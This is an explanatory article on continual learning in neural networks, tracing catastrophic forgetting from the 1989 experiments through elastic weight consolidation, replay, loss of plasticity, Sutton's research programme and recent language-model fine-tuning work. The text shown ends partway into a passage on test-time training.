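# Continual learning: from catastrophic forgetting to a claimed AGI bottleneck

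## Two meanings of continual learning, and why neural networks forget

Continual learning is the ability of a machine-learning system to keep acquiring knowledge and skills without losing those it already has. People do this routinely, but artificial neural networks, the technology behind today's language models, are bad at it. According to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), an overview of the field, deep networks "almost completely lack this ability", although they rival human intelligence in other ways. A network trained on something new tends to lose what it learned before, sometimes within a few rounds of training. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, or catastrophic interference.

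The term "continual learning" now has two senses that are easy to confuse. In research, it is the problem of training one model on a sequence of datasets or tasks so that it learns the new ones without losing what it learned from the old ones. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formulation. Tasks 1 to K arrive one after another, each with its own data and its own loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are. At step k, the model trains on task k with little or no access to the earlier data, but the goal is to keep the sum of the expected losses on all tasks from 1 to k low.

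In the other sense, continual learning means that a deployed AI learns on the job, improving with experience and feedback as an employee does. This sense comes from arguments about when AI will be able to do most human jobs, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel did much to popularise it in 2025. Today's chatbots mostly don't learn this way by changing their weights, the numbers that hold what they have learned. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, explains that developers freeze a model's weights when they release it. A chatbot that seems to remember its user is looking things up in a separate store of notes.

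Suppose a developer trains a studio's AI video editor on colour grading, then subtitles, then sound mixing over six months, and after each round it still does the earlier tasks as well as before. That model passes the research test for continual learning. It could still work poorly for the studio in month six, because nobody turned the director's complaints about jump cuts into a training set and the model never learned that she hates them. Another AI editor, whose weights never change, might keep a growing file of notes about the director's taste and do better work every week. It would be learning on the job without doing continual learning in the research sense.

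Hou and colleagues trace the older sense to three assumptions that researchers rarely stated: learning happens in a training stage before deployment, the weights store what the model learns, and the updates use data that somebody has already collected or supplied. An employee's learning fits none of these very well. Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago, told Transformer that to learn as humans do, a system would have to collect its own training data from new experiences and figure out what problem it is trying to solve, as well as learn new things without overwriting old ones. Preventing forgetting would therefore provide only part of what a system needs to learn on the job. But forgetting is the part of the problem that has been studied experimentally for longest, and two weights are enough to show its basic mechanism.

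### How new training overwrites old

Most networks learn by gradient descent. The training program shows the network an example, measures the error in its answer, and adjusts each weight up or down in proportion to how much changing that weight would reduce the error. It then repeats this with the next example. The procedure does not protect the network's answers to examples that are no longer in the training data.

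A simple example is a model with two weights that computes w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂, with both weights starting at zero. Task A has the input (1, 1) and the target 1. Both inputs contribute equally to the error, so gradient descent raises both weights equally, and training stops at (0.5, 0.5), where the output is 1. The model is then trained on task B, which has the input (1, 0) and the target 1. At first it outputs 0.5. Only the first input is active, so only the first weight changes, and training stops at (1, 0.5), where the output for task B is 1. For task A, however, the model now outputs 1.5 instead of 1.

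The model has enough capacity for both tasks, since the weights (1, 0) solve both. Training on A alone didn't find them because any two weights that add up to 1 solve A, and gradient descent went to the nearest pair. Training on B then left the second weight unchanged because B doesn't depend on it. Alternating between the tasks fixes this. Returning to A from (1, 0.5) moves the weights to (0.75, 0.25), and returning to B moves them to (1, 0.25), where the output for A is 1.25. Another round brings it to 1.125. The error on A halves each round, and the weights approach (1, 0).

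How much training on B damages A's answer depends on the overlap between their inputs. A training step on B moves the weights along B's input, which changes A's answer in proportion to the product x_A·x_B, here 1×1 + 1×0 = 1. If B's input had been (1, −1), the product would have been zero, and training on B would have moved the weights from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0) without changing A's answer. The same principle applies to real networks, but because they have layers of hidden units between input and output, the overlap between internal patterns of activity matters too.

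### The experiments of 1989 and 1990

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed how severe this could be. They wanted to know whether neural networks, then usually called connectionist networks, could serve as models of human memory, and they tested one on simple addition, which children learn in stages. Their network, as described in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (Hetherington and Seidenberg, 1989), had 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units. Three neighbouring units represented each digit, and digits that differ by one shared two of their three units, so the inputs for 1+4 and 2+4 were very similar.

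McCloskey and Cohen first trained the network on the 17 "ones" facts (1+1 to 9+1, and 1+2 to 1+9) until it got them all right. Then they trained it only on the "twos" facts. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the first decade of this research, reports that accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five learning trials on the twos, to 1% after ten, and to zero by trial 15.

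In a second experiment, McCloskey and Cohen copied a 1959 study by Barnes and Underwood, in which people learned pairs of a nonsense syllable and an adjective, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. The people forgot the old pairs gradually, but the network forgot them catastrophically. McCloskey and Cohen tried changing the number of hidden units and the learning rate, overtraining the network on the first list, and freezing some of the weights. None of these changes helped enough, as the Wikipedia article *Catastrophic interference* recounts.

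Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid forgetting in networks that studied items one after another and then had to recognise them. He also found that more learning often made it harder for the networks to tell studied items from new ones, when it should have made it easier. French cites Sharkey and Sharkey's (1995) explanation that these networks "recognise" an item by reproducing it at the output. A network that has seen enough items learns to copy any input, so it also "recognises" items it has never seen.

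Hetherington and Seidenberg reran the addition experiment and confirmed its result. Out of 16 ones problems, the network got 8.6 right on average after one pass through the twos, and 2.8 after five. But they doubted that this was the right test, because no school stops mentioning the ones when it moves on to the twos.

Their first piece of evidence was how quickly the network relearned. After forty passes through the twos it scored only 12.5% on the ones, but three passes of retraining brought it back to 86.3% and five to 97.5%. It relearned the ones faster than it learned the threes, which it had never seen, so some trace of the old knowledge had survived in the weights. Their second piece of evidence came from phasing new problems in while phasing old ones out, much as a school workbook does. Thirty-five passes after its last practice on the ones, the network still got 91% of them right.

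That is a fair criticism of the experiment as a model of childhood. But phasing out old problems slowly is less useful to engineers, because it requires having the old problems, and in the research sense of continual learning the old data is mostly gone. Later work found a more encouraging exception. *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* describes Hetherington's technique of first training the network on many items of the same type as those it will learn later. McRae and Hetherington reported in 1993 that this eliminated the interference in domains with a lot of internal structure. French's intuitive explanation is that once a network has captured the regularities of a domain, a new item resembles the old ones and requires little change to the network.

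No one warned that the problem was this severe until 1989. According to McCloskey and Cohen, people in the field knew about the interference but described it as mild or easy to avoid. Normal practice also hid the problem, because researchers usually presented all the examples together, over and over, which is a larger version of the alternating schedule in the two-weight example.

### Stability, plasticity and two memory systems

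Stephen Grossberg and Gail Carpenter had already named the general problem in the 1980s. Their stability-plasticity dilemma is that any memory must be plastic enough to take in new input and stable enough that new input doesn't destroy what it already holds. A lookup table is perfectly stable because each item has its own row, but it has no information about items it doesn't contain. A neural network can generalize to new items because related items share weights. Because of this sharing, what it learns about robins helps it with sparrows, but training on sparrows can also overwrite what it learned about robins.

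Most early remedies made networks more stable by reducing how much different items shared the same units. Carpenter and Grossberg's networks, based on adaptive resonance theory, sent unfamiliar input to unused units. French "sharpened" the activity in the hidden layer so that only a few units responded to each item. This cut forgetting substantially, provided there were not too many items to learn, but sparse codes of this kind generalised less well to new items.

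Mammals seem to learn differently. In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) proposed that the brain divides learning between two systems. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, stores an episode after one or a few exposures, in a sparse code that keeps similar episodes distinct. The neocortex, the brain's large outer layer, learns slowly, in overlapping codes that capture what many experiences have in common. The hippocampus later reactivates its stored episodes during recollection, idle moments and sleep. Each reactivation slightly changes the connections in the neocortex, until the neocortex can support the memory without the hippocampus.

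Much of the evidence comes from brain damage. In the 1950s surgeons removed large parts of the hippocampal system from both sides of the brain of a patient known as HM. He could hardly form new memories of events and had lost those from the weeks and months before, but his intellect and older memories seemed intact. In later experiments, rats that lost the hippocampus within a day of learning something performed at chance when tested on it, while rats that lost it later did much better. Older memories survived the surgery better, which is hard to explain if memories simply fade, so something must have moved or changed between learning and surgery.

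There is also direct evidence of reactivation. Wilson and McNaughton recorded 50 to 100 hippocampal cells at once in rats. Cells that fired together while the rats explored an environment fired together again during later sleep, but had not done so during sleep before the exploration. However, McClelland and colleagues conceded that they had little direct evidence that the hippocampus then reinstates patterns in the neocortex.

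They used artificial networks to explain why the brain would need two systems if everything ends up in the neocortex anyway. They trained a network on facts about plants and animals for 500 passes, making small weight changes and mixing all the facts together. Changes that suited only one fact tended to cancel out, while changes that suited many added up, and the network came to represent similar creatures in similar ways. They then added facts about penguins, which are birds that swim. Training on the penguin facts alone damaged what the network had learned about other animals, while mixing them in with the rest was slower but did little harm. On this account, the hippocampus stores new experiences so that the neocortex can learn them gradually, interleaved with everything else.

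Engineers can reduce forgetting with replay, which means mixing old examples, or generated substitutes, into the new training data. Ratcliff and others had already found that rehearsing old items reduced forgetting. In 1995 Anthony Robins got a good part of the benefit without any old data. He fed random inputs to the trained network, recorded its outputs, and mixed these pairs in with the new items, so that training also reinforced the network's earlier behaviour. Deep learning researchers later revived replay and also used methods such as elastic weight consolidation, which limits changes to the weights that matter most for old tasks.

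Animals can also seem to lose earlier learning when they learn something new. French reports work by André Ferrara on rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds, then after 40 again. They were no faster returning to 40 seconds than they had been switching to 8, as though nothing of the original learning remained. Rats that had learned both delays together could later switch between them quickly. A simple network behaves in much the same way, yet the evidence of reactivation in sleep also came from rats. Timing may not be the kind of memory that the hippocampus preserves.

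In 2016, Dharshan Kumaran, Demis Hassabis and McClelland revised the theory, arguing that the neocortex can learn quickly when new information fits existing knowledge. This is similar to McRae and Hetherington's results with pretrained networks. They also suggested that replay favours some experiences, such as surprising or rewarding ones, so the neocortex need not learn from events in proportion to how often they happened.

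### Learners that were meant to keep going

While the work described so far aims to limit forgetting, a separate line of research studied how a machine could build on what it had learned. Mark Ring's 1994 doctoral thesis at the University of Texas, *Continual Learning in Reinforcement Environments*, described an agent that learns by trial and error and uses its existing skills as parts of more complicated ones. His system, CHILD, worked through mazes of increasing difficulty. When training kept pushing one of its weights up in some situations and down in others, CHILD added a new unit to distinguish those situations. *The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* places CHILD at the start of continual reinforcement learning.

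In the mid-1990s, Sebastian Thrun and Tom Mitchell studied what they called lifelong learning. They pointed out that a robot faces many tasks over its life, usually with the same body and often in the same surroundings, and asked how the early tasks could make the later ones easier. They wanted a robot to need fewer attempts at its tenth task than at its first. A system can pass every test of forgetting without learning later tasks in fewer attempts.

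Mitchell's group at Carnegie Mellon University later built NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, which is the best-known attempt at a machine that never stops learning. It began reading the web continuously in January 2010. The team gave it a list of categories and relations, such as "city" or "team plays sport", with a handful of examples of each. NELL looked for phrases that tended to surround the known examples, used those phrases to find new candidates, and added the most convincing candidates to its knowledge base, where they served as examples for the next round. Other extraction methods ran alongside this one, including one that used lists and tables on web pages, and NELL gave more weight to candidates that more than one method found. Rules about which categories exclude each other removed some of the mistakes.

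In its first 67 days NELL collected 242,453 beliefs, and the team estimated from samples that 74% of them were correct. Accuracy fell from about 90% for beliefs collected in the first third of the run to 57% for those collected in the last third. By 2018 the knowledge base contained about 120 million beliefs, held with varying degrees of confidence.

NELL kept its knowledge in a database, so new facts did not overwrite old ones as they do in a neural network's weights. But it also kept its errors and learned from them. It once classified "internet cookies" as baked goods. Because people write about deleting both internet cookies and files, NELL then inferred that computer files were baked goods too. Mitchell's team had to correct it by hand.

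## Remedies for forgetting, and networks that stop learning

Most deep-learning remedies for forgetting fall into three families. Regularization methods limit changes to the weights that old tasks depend on, replay methods retrain the network on old examples, and architectural methods give each task its own part of the network. How well they work depends heavily on how much information about the task the network is given at test time. Researchers later found that, apart from forgetting, networks trained for long enough on changing data get worse at learning anything new.

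### Elastic weight consolidation

The best-known regularization method is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), from the AI company DeepMind. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They reasoned that because many settings of the weights solve the same task, a large network probably has a solution to task B close to the one it found for task A. While the network trains on B, EWC pulls each weight back towards its value after A, like a spring that is stiffer for weights that matter more to A.

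The method comes from treating training as a search for the most probable weights θ given the data. If the data consists of two independent sets, D_A and D_B, Bayes' rule gives:

log p(θ | D_A, D_B) = log p(D_B | θ) + log p(θ | D_A) − log p(D_B)

The term log p(D_B | θ) is the loss on task B with its sign flipped, and log p(D_B) doesn't depend on the weights. Everything that A contributes is in p(θ | D_A), so a training program that knew this distribution could throw A's data away. For a large network it is too complicated to compute. Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximated it with a separate bell curve for each weight, centred on the weight's value after A. The logarithm of a bell curve is a parabola, which leads to this loss:

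L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2)·Fᵢ·(θᵢ − θᴬᵢ)²

Here L_B is the loss on task B alone, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θᴬᵢ is its value at the end of training on A. The number λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. Fᵢ, the i-th diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix, measures how important weight i is to A. It is the average, over A's data, of the squared derivative with respect to that weight of the log-probability of the network's output.

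In the two-weight model from the previous section, training on A ended at (0.5, 0.5). Both weights affect A's output equally, so F = (1, 1). With λ = 1, training on B then minimises:

½(w₁ − 1)² + ½(w₁ − 0.5)² + ½(w₂ − 0.5)²

The minimum is at (0.75, 0.5), where the model outputs 1.25 for A and 0.75 for B. Both outputs should be 1, so the model is wrong by 0.25 on each task. Changing λ shifts error from one task to the other, but the two errors always add up to 0.5.

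Task A only requires the two weights to add up to 1, so raising w₁ does no harm if w₂ falls by the same amount. But the diagonal penalty has a separate term for each weight, so it increases anyway. The full Fisher matrix also has entries for pairs of weights, which account for how a change in one can offset a change in the other. With these entries, the penalty in this example becomes ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)², which is zero for every solution of A, and training reaches (1, 0), the right answer for both tasks. The drawback is that for a network with a million weights, the full matrix has a trillion entries, while the diagonal has a million.

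Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the diagonal version on permuted MNIST, a series of tasks made from a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. Each task shuffles the pixels of every image in its own fixed way. With ordinary training, the network forgot earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to all weights equally protected task A better but left the network too little freedom to learn task B. With EWC, the network learned a long series of tasks with only a modest rise in errors, whereas earlier methods had managed two at most. In a replication under the same title, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) also found that networks forgot much less with EWC than with ordinary training, though they learned new tasks slightly less well.

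In a second, harder test, an agent learned ten Atari games, switching between them in random order. Scores for each game ranged from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better, so the maximum total was 10. The total stayed below 1 without EWC, while with EWC the agent learned several games but did not match ten separate networks. The agent also had help from a separate store of recent experience for each game, a few game-specific parameters, and a module that identified the current game.

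To see why EWC fell short, Kirkpatrick and colleagues added noise to the weights of a network trained on one game. The noise lowered the score even in directions that the Fisher estimate had marked as irrelevant, so EWC was leaving some important weights unprotected.

### Replay and separate parts

Replay corrects the damage directly by training on old examples, as returning to task A did in the two-weight model, so it needs no estimate of which weights matter. The simplest version stores some of the old data. Deep generative replay trains a second network to imitate old inputs, and a saved copy of the main network labels them. The generator would forget too, so it also trains on its own earlier imitations. A third method, learning without forgetting, records the old network's outputs for the new task's inputs, then trains the network to keep giving similar outputs while it learns the new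 task. It needs neither stored old data nor a generator.

Stored examples take up memory, and privacy concerns can rule out keeping them. Kirkpatrick and colleagues considered replay impractical for large numbers of tasks because the store has to grow with each one. A generative model can replace the stored examples, but it adds parameters. In the experiments in *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022), methods with a generative model used up to three times as many parameters as the others.

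Architectural methods keep tasks apart inside the network. Progressive networks add a new column of layers for each task and freeze the old ones. Sideways connections let the new column use features that earlier columns have learned, as a diagram in *An Appraisal of Incremental Learning Methods* illustrates. Freezing the old columns rules out forgetting, but the network grows with every task. Masking methods keep the network's size fixed. One of them, context-dependent gating, switches off a different random subset of hidden units for each task, which reduces interference, though the tasks have to share a limited number of units. In both approaches, selecting the right column or mask requires knowing which task an input belongs to.

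### What the network knows at test time

Van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, showed how much that knowledge matters. They used split MNIST, in which a network learns the digits in five pairs: 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. After training, they tested it in three ways:

- **Task-incremental learning:** the network knows which pair an image comes from and only has to choose between, say, 0 and 1.
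- **Domain-incremental learning:** the network doesn't know the pair, but only has to answer whether the digit is the first or second of its pair. With the pairs in this order, that means telling even digits from odd ones.
- **Class-incremental learning:** the network has to name the digit, choosing from all ten.

Their average scores across all five pairs were:

| Training method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
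|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 87.2% | 59.2% | 19.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 98.6% | 64.0% | 20.0% |
| Generated replay | 99.5% | 95.7% | 90.8% |
| All data at once | 99.7% | 98.4% | 97.9% |

A network that recognises only the last two digits it learned would score about 20% on the class-incremental test, so EWC achieved almost nothing there. Van de Ven and colleagues attribute this to a gap in training: a network can remember how to tell 0 from 1, and learn to tell 2 from 3, without ever comparing a 1 with a 2. Replay puts old and new digits in the same training batch, so the network compares them. In the 2022 experiments, replaying stored images worked about as well as replaying generated ones, scoring 88.8% on the class-incremental test with 100 stored images per digit.

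The choice of dataset matters too. On permuted MNIST, which DeepMind had used, EWC scored 94.3% even when the network wasn't given the identity of the shuffle, so that result alone could make the problem look nearly solved.

High scores on the task-incremental test can also mislead. Van de Ven and colleagues divided a fixed number of parameters among separate small networks, one per task, which makes forgetting impossible. They tested these networks on CIFAR-100, a set of colour photographs, split into ten tasks. The separate networks averaged 76.8% accuracy, slightly ahead of the 76.3% for a single shared network trained with EWC. EWC had prevented most of the forgetting, but sharing one network across tasks gave no overall benefit.

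Critics often call these benchmarks artificial because real data doesn't arrive in blocks with no overlap, and researchers have largely dropped permuted MNIST for this reason. Van de Ven and colleagues accept that the standard setting reflects the real world poorly, but argue that separate blocks make each difficulty easier to study in isolation. They add that the same three scenarios apply to streams where one kind of data gradually replaces another.

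That reply is more convincing for failures than for successes. A method that can't tell ten handwritten digits apart is unlikely to cope with anything harder, but success on digits may not carry over to harder tasks. On the class-incremental version of CIFAR-100, deep generative replay scored 9.7%, barely better than the 7.7% for no remedy. Replaying stored examples reached 37.6%, compared with 49.8% for training on all the data at once.

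### When networks stop learning

Even a network that remembered everything could be useless if it could no longer learn, a problem researchers call loss of plasticity. Psychologists saw signs of it in small networks around 2000, but clear evidence in modern networks came much later.

Some of that evidence came from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Nikishin and colleagues found that agents overfit to their early experience, which harmed their later learning. To remedy this, they periodically reset the last few layers of the network to random weights while keeping the store of past experience. Many agents did better after these resets. Before the resets, their networks had become worse at learning from new data than a freshly reset network.

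In reinforcement learning, though, an agent's behaviour affects the data it gets, which makes the cause of a decline hard to isolate. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, therefore used a simpler problem based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained a network to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, using 600 images of each. They tested it on new images of the same two kinds, then continued with another pair, through thousands of pairs. On average the later pairs were no harder than the earlier ones.

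Accuracy still fell, from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, according to the preprint *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023). By then the network was about as accurate as a linear network, which has no hidden layers. Forgetting can't explain the fall, because each test covered only the pair the network had just studied.

In another experiment, the team added CIFAR-100 classes five at a time and kept all the old images in the training data. At first the network did better than one trained from scratch on the same classes. After 40 classes it began to fall behind, and by 100 its accuracy was 5% lower. The network had lost plasticity even though it kept training on the old images.

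Both problems can occur together. A simulated four-legged robot got better at walking for about 3 million training steps, then got steadily worse. After 20 million steps, it failed every time. It had forgotten how to walk and could not relearn. Researchers typically stop such experiments after about 3 million steps, too early to see the collapse.

Dohare and colleagues found three changes inside networks that were losing plasticity. Some hidden units died, meaning they output zero for every example. A dead unit gets no gradient, so its incoming weights stop changing. The remaining weights kept growing, which tends to slow gradient descent. The units also became more alike, until a few of them could produce nearly all of their layer's output.

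These changes probably cause some of the loss, since methods that counteract them reduce it. But there must be other causes, because dropout, a common technique that randomly switches units off during training, made the loss worse without much effect on any of the three changes. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, also made the loss much worse.

The team's own remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting the units that contribute least. It gives each hidden unit a utility score u and updates the score at every training step:

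u ← 0.99·u + 0.01·|h|·Σ|w|

Here h is the unit's output and Σ|w| is the total size of its outgoing weights. Every so often, the algorithm gives the unit with the lowest score new random incoming weights. It sets the outgoing weights to zero so the new unit doesn't disturb the rest of the network. A new unit starts with a score of zero, so the algorithm protects it from another reset until it has had time to become useful. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the algorithm replaced about one unit in the last 512-unit layer every 200 steps.

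With continual backpropagation, the network did better on the 5,000th ImageNet pair than on the first. It was only slightly more accurate than a network reset completely for each pair, but it needed 10 passes through the data instead of about 125. A simpler method, pulling all the weights gently towards their starting values, may work as well. It gave similar accuracy on new images in *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023).

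None of this prevents forgetting. The utility score reflects only current data, so the algorithm can reset a unit that an old task depends on. EWC has the opposite weakness, because each finished task adds another penalty on changing the weights, which leaves them less free to change for the next task.

### Sutton's case for learning throughout life

Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning who co-wrote the plasticity study, said on a podcast by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, that the phrase "continual learning" should be unnecessary because all natural learning is continual. In 2022 he and colleagues at the University of Alberta published the Alberta Plan, a 12-step research programme for agents that learn throughout their lives. Its second step is continual deep learning. Sutton considers this step almost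 the most important, because an agent that could keep learning could also keep its model of the world up to date and plan with it.

In 2025 Sutton and his former student David Silver made a similar case in an essay, "Welcome to the Era of Experience". They argued that human data can improve AI only up to a point, and that agents will have to learn mainly from the results of their own actions. That September, Sutton told Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that language models learn to imitate what people say and have no goal, so they can't tell from what happens in the world when they are wrong. Fortune (2026) reported that Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence.

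This programme is based on what Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed call the big world hypothesis, the idea that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains other agents that are just as complex. An agent can therefore only approximate the world, and it does best to fit that approximation to the part it is currently in. When it moves to another part, or the world changes, it has to learn again. Javed and Sutton think simulations made by people can't replace this continual learning, because people have to notice and fix whatever the simulation gets wrong.

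This is a good argument that agents have to keep adapting, but it doesn't show that their weights have to change, since an assistant can also adapt by keeping notes. Javed accepts that some knowledge can stay in the model's context, but he thinks the weights need to change too. His example is people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and can no longer walk. Over two or three years, they can learn to walk again by watching their feet. It is less clear whether an office job ever requires relearning on that scale.

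In 2026 Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab in Toronto to build such agents. Sutton says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with two methods. The first gives every weight its own step size, which the system learns during training, so that weights holding established knowledge hardly change. The second keeps generating new units and testing whether they are useful, as continual backpropagation does.

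The two-weight model shows why he needs both. Training on B changes only w₁, so a smaller step size for w₁ protects A only by slowing learning on B. If the model instead used x₁ − x₂ and x₂ as its inputs, task A would become (0, 1) and task B (1, 0), and neither would affect the other. But the system would have to discover features like these and keep them while learning something else. Continual backpropagation's utility score doesn't reward that, although Dohare and colleagues suggest that a longer-term score might.

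Learning good step sizes is also an unsolved problem. The common algorithms Adam and RMSProp adjust the step size for each weight, but *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that they do this badly even in a simple continual problem. Sutton presented OaK, his design for a complete agent, in 2025. According to notes by the blogger galtay, he listed some of its parts as dependent on progress in continual deep learning.

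Sutton's published experiments are strong evidence that networks lose plasticity when trained by standard methods on long sequences of tasks, and that small networks can avoid this. The experiments don't test his claim about forgetting or include language models. Dohare and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a systematic study of language models was impossible because a single training run cost millions of dollars. In their experiments with networks of different sizes, the largest networks lost the least plasticity but still lost some. The team also expected little benefit from preventing plasticity loss in models that developers fine-tune only a few times, because the loss builds up over many tasks.

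Oak Lab can't add its methods to an existing language model. Javed says a model would have to learn its step sizes along with everything else, which means training a new one from scratch. Sutton hopes to have the combined method working within a couple of years.

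## Language models that keep learning: methods, tests and safety

Oak Lab plans to train a new kind of model from scratch, but most research on continual learning in language models starts from existing models. A developer first trains a model to predict text (pretraining), then fine-tunes it by training it further on a smaller set of examples or with reinforcement learning. Changing the weights after release takes another training run. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Static Models* that repeating all of pretraining costs too much to do often. It therefore makes sense to continue from the existing weights.

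Mixing old data with the new makes continued training workable. For continual pretraining, Hou and colleagues raise the learning rate again and add a small share of the original text. Models with 405 million and 10 billion parameters learned from new text this way and performed almost as well as before on the old. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes replay at a later stage, when fine-tuning the open model Nemotron 3 Super on new tasks. The training mix included some of the model's original fine-tuning data and examples that the model itself had generated.

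### What new training does to old skills

A language model can fail a test on information it still stores. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) invented biographies for 200,000 people. They pretrained a model on half of the biographies, trained it to answer questions about those people, and then trained it on facts about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

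They then retrained the model briefly on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half, where it got about 96% right. The retraining didn't contain those answers, so the model must have kept them through the training on new people and lost only the ability to produce them when asked. Zheng and colleagues call this apparent loss spurious forgetting. Freezing the model's bottom layers during new training raised accuracy on old tasks from 11% to 44% without any old data, while other methods reached 22% at most.

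Not all forgetting is spurious. In *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models on a series of tasks, then retrained only the output layer. For models trained with replay or distillation, this retraining closed 96–99% of the gap to a model trained on all the tasks together. For models trained with plain fine-tuning, it closed only about three quarters of the gap, so some of the damage was deeper in the network.

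Replay is easier for language models than for the image classifiers in the previous section, because a language model can generate text like the data it was trained on. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 205 million parameters on mathematical text while penalizing changes to its predictions on text it had generated beforehand. This nearly eliminated forgetting and worked as well as the real pretraining data. The method also worked when Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model, learned a language for designing computer chips. Given only the marker that opens a text, the model produced articles, stories and code much like its training data.

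*On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar result for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. After plain fine-tuning on a series of tasks, the model's scores on earlier tasks had fallen by an average of 13.93 points. When training also replayed the model's own outputs, the average drop was 0.65 points with a 10% replay budget and 2.29 points with a 1% budget.

Replay can't help much if the model has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained two models of 6 million parameters on English and some Spanish, one on 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter and the other on 17,000. The first could then improve in Spanish without getting worse in English, but the second could improve in one language only by getting worse in the other. Developers train some small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter because small models are cheaper to run. Those models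 may be among the hardest to keep updating.

Researchers also disagree about whether the type of fine-tuning matters. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce answers that usually come from another source, while reinforcement learning rewards the model's own successful attempts. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on maths, science questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for each method. When both methods reached the same score on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's old abilities.

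They explained this with KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the original ones. Forgetting increased with this distance, measured on the new task. Reinforcement learning tends to keep the distance small because it strengthens answers the model already sometimes gives. But in a small image network, supervised training on labels chosen to minimize this distance caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning preserved more of a 3-billion-parameter model's internal circuits, though the model learned the new task more slowly.

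In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (November 2026), Joshi, Srebro and Malach argued that much of the forgetting blamed on supervised fine-tuning comes from badly chosen settings. When they taught Qwen2.5-7B to use tools, a lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced performance on the new task by 1.03 points but reduced forgetting on old tasks by 9.27 points. In another test, on Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning matched reinforcement learning on the new task with essentially no forgetting.

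Shenfeld and colleagues also tried many settings, so poor tuning may not explain their whole result, but the newer experiments make it hard to argue that a model must learn from its own outputs to avoid forgetting. Small steps may be another way to keep the model's behaviour close to the original. If so, the size of the weight changes is a poor measure of how close it stays, because Joshi and colleagues found that it didn't predict which runs would forget badly.

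Editing individual facts in a model's weights scales badly. If a country gets a new prime minister, the answers to many related questions change too, and editing one answer doesn't reliably correct the others. Each edit also alters weights that other facts depend on, so making thousands of edits risks forgetting, just as training on a long series of small tasks does.

### Notes, context or weights

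A deployed AI can keep what it learns on the job in written notes, in its context window or in its weights. Writing notes takes little compute, and people can read and correct them, but the model has to find the right ones. *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2026) found that old and new experiences compete for limited space in the context window, so the stability-plasticity dilemma reappears as a retrieval problem.

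Dwarkesh Patel doubts that notes can teach a skill at all. In his essay *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he imagines a series of saxophone beginners who each read the previous students' notes before playing for the first time. None of them plays well, no matter how many came before. The argument works for the saxophone but applies less clearly to office work, since companies pass on a lot of that work in writing and the model reading the notes is rarely a complete beginner.

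Keeping the full history in context preserves details that notes leave out, and the model can use them at once. The cost is memory, because the model stores intermediate results for every token. In another essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel compares this with training for Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters. Each token of context takes 320 kilobytes of working memory. The weights take 16 bits each, and the model trained on 15 trillion tokens:

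70 billion × 16 bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.075 bits per token

The difference is about 35 million times. A little over 400,000 tokens of context would fill as much memory as all the weights.

This ratio compares storage, not knowledge. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to record which one appeared. Most of the 320 kilobytes holds results that the model could recompute from the text, and several methods already shrink them. But the storage required is still the reason nobody can just let the context grow for years.

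Weights have the opposite problem. They are compact, but gradient descent usually needs many examples, and one customer may explain a preference only once.

### Updating weights during use

Test-time training changes some of the weights while the model reads. In a design that Yu Sun and colleagues published in 2024, a layer's memory is itself a small model with weights W. For each token, the layer tries to reconstruct one representation of the token from another, measures its error ℓ, and takes a step of gradient descent:

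W ← W − η∇ℓ(W)

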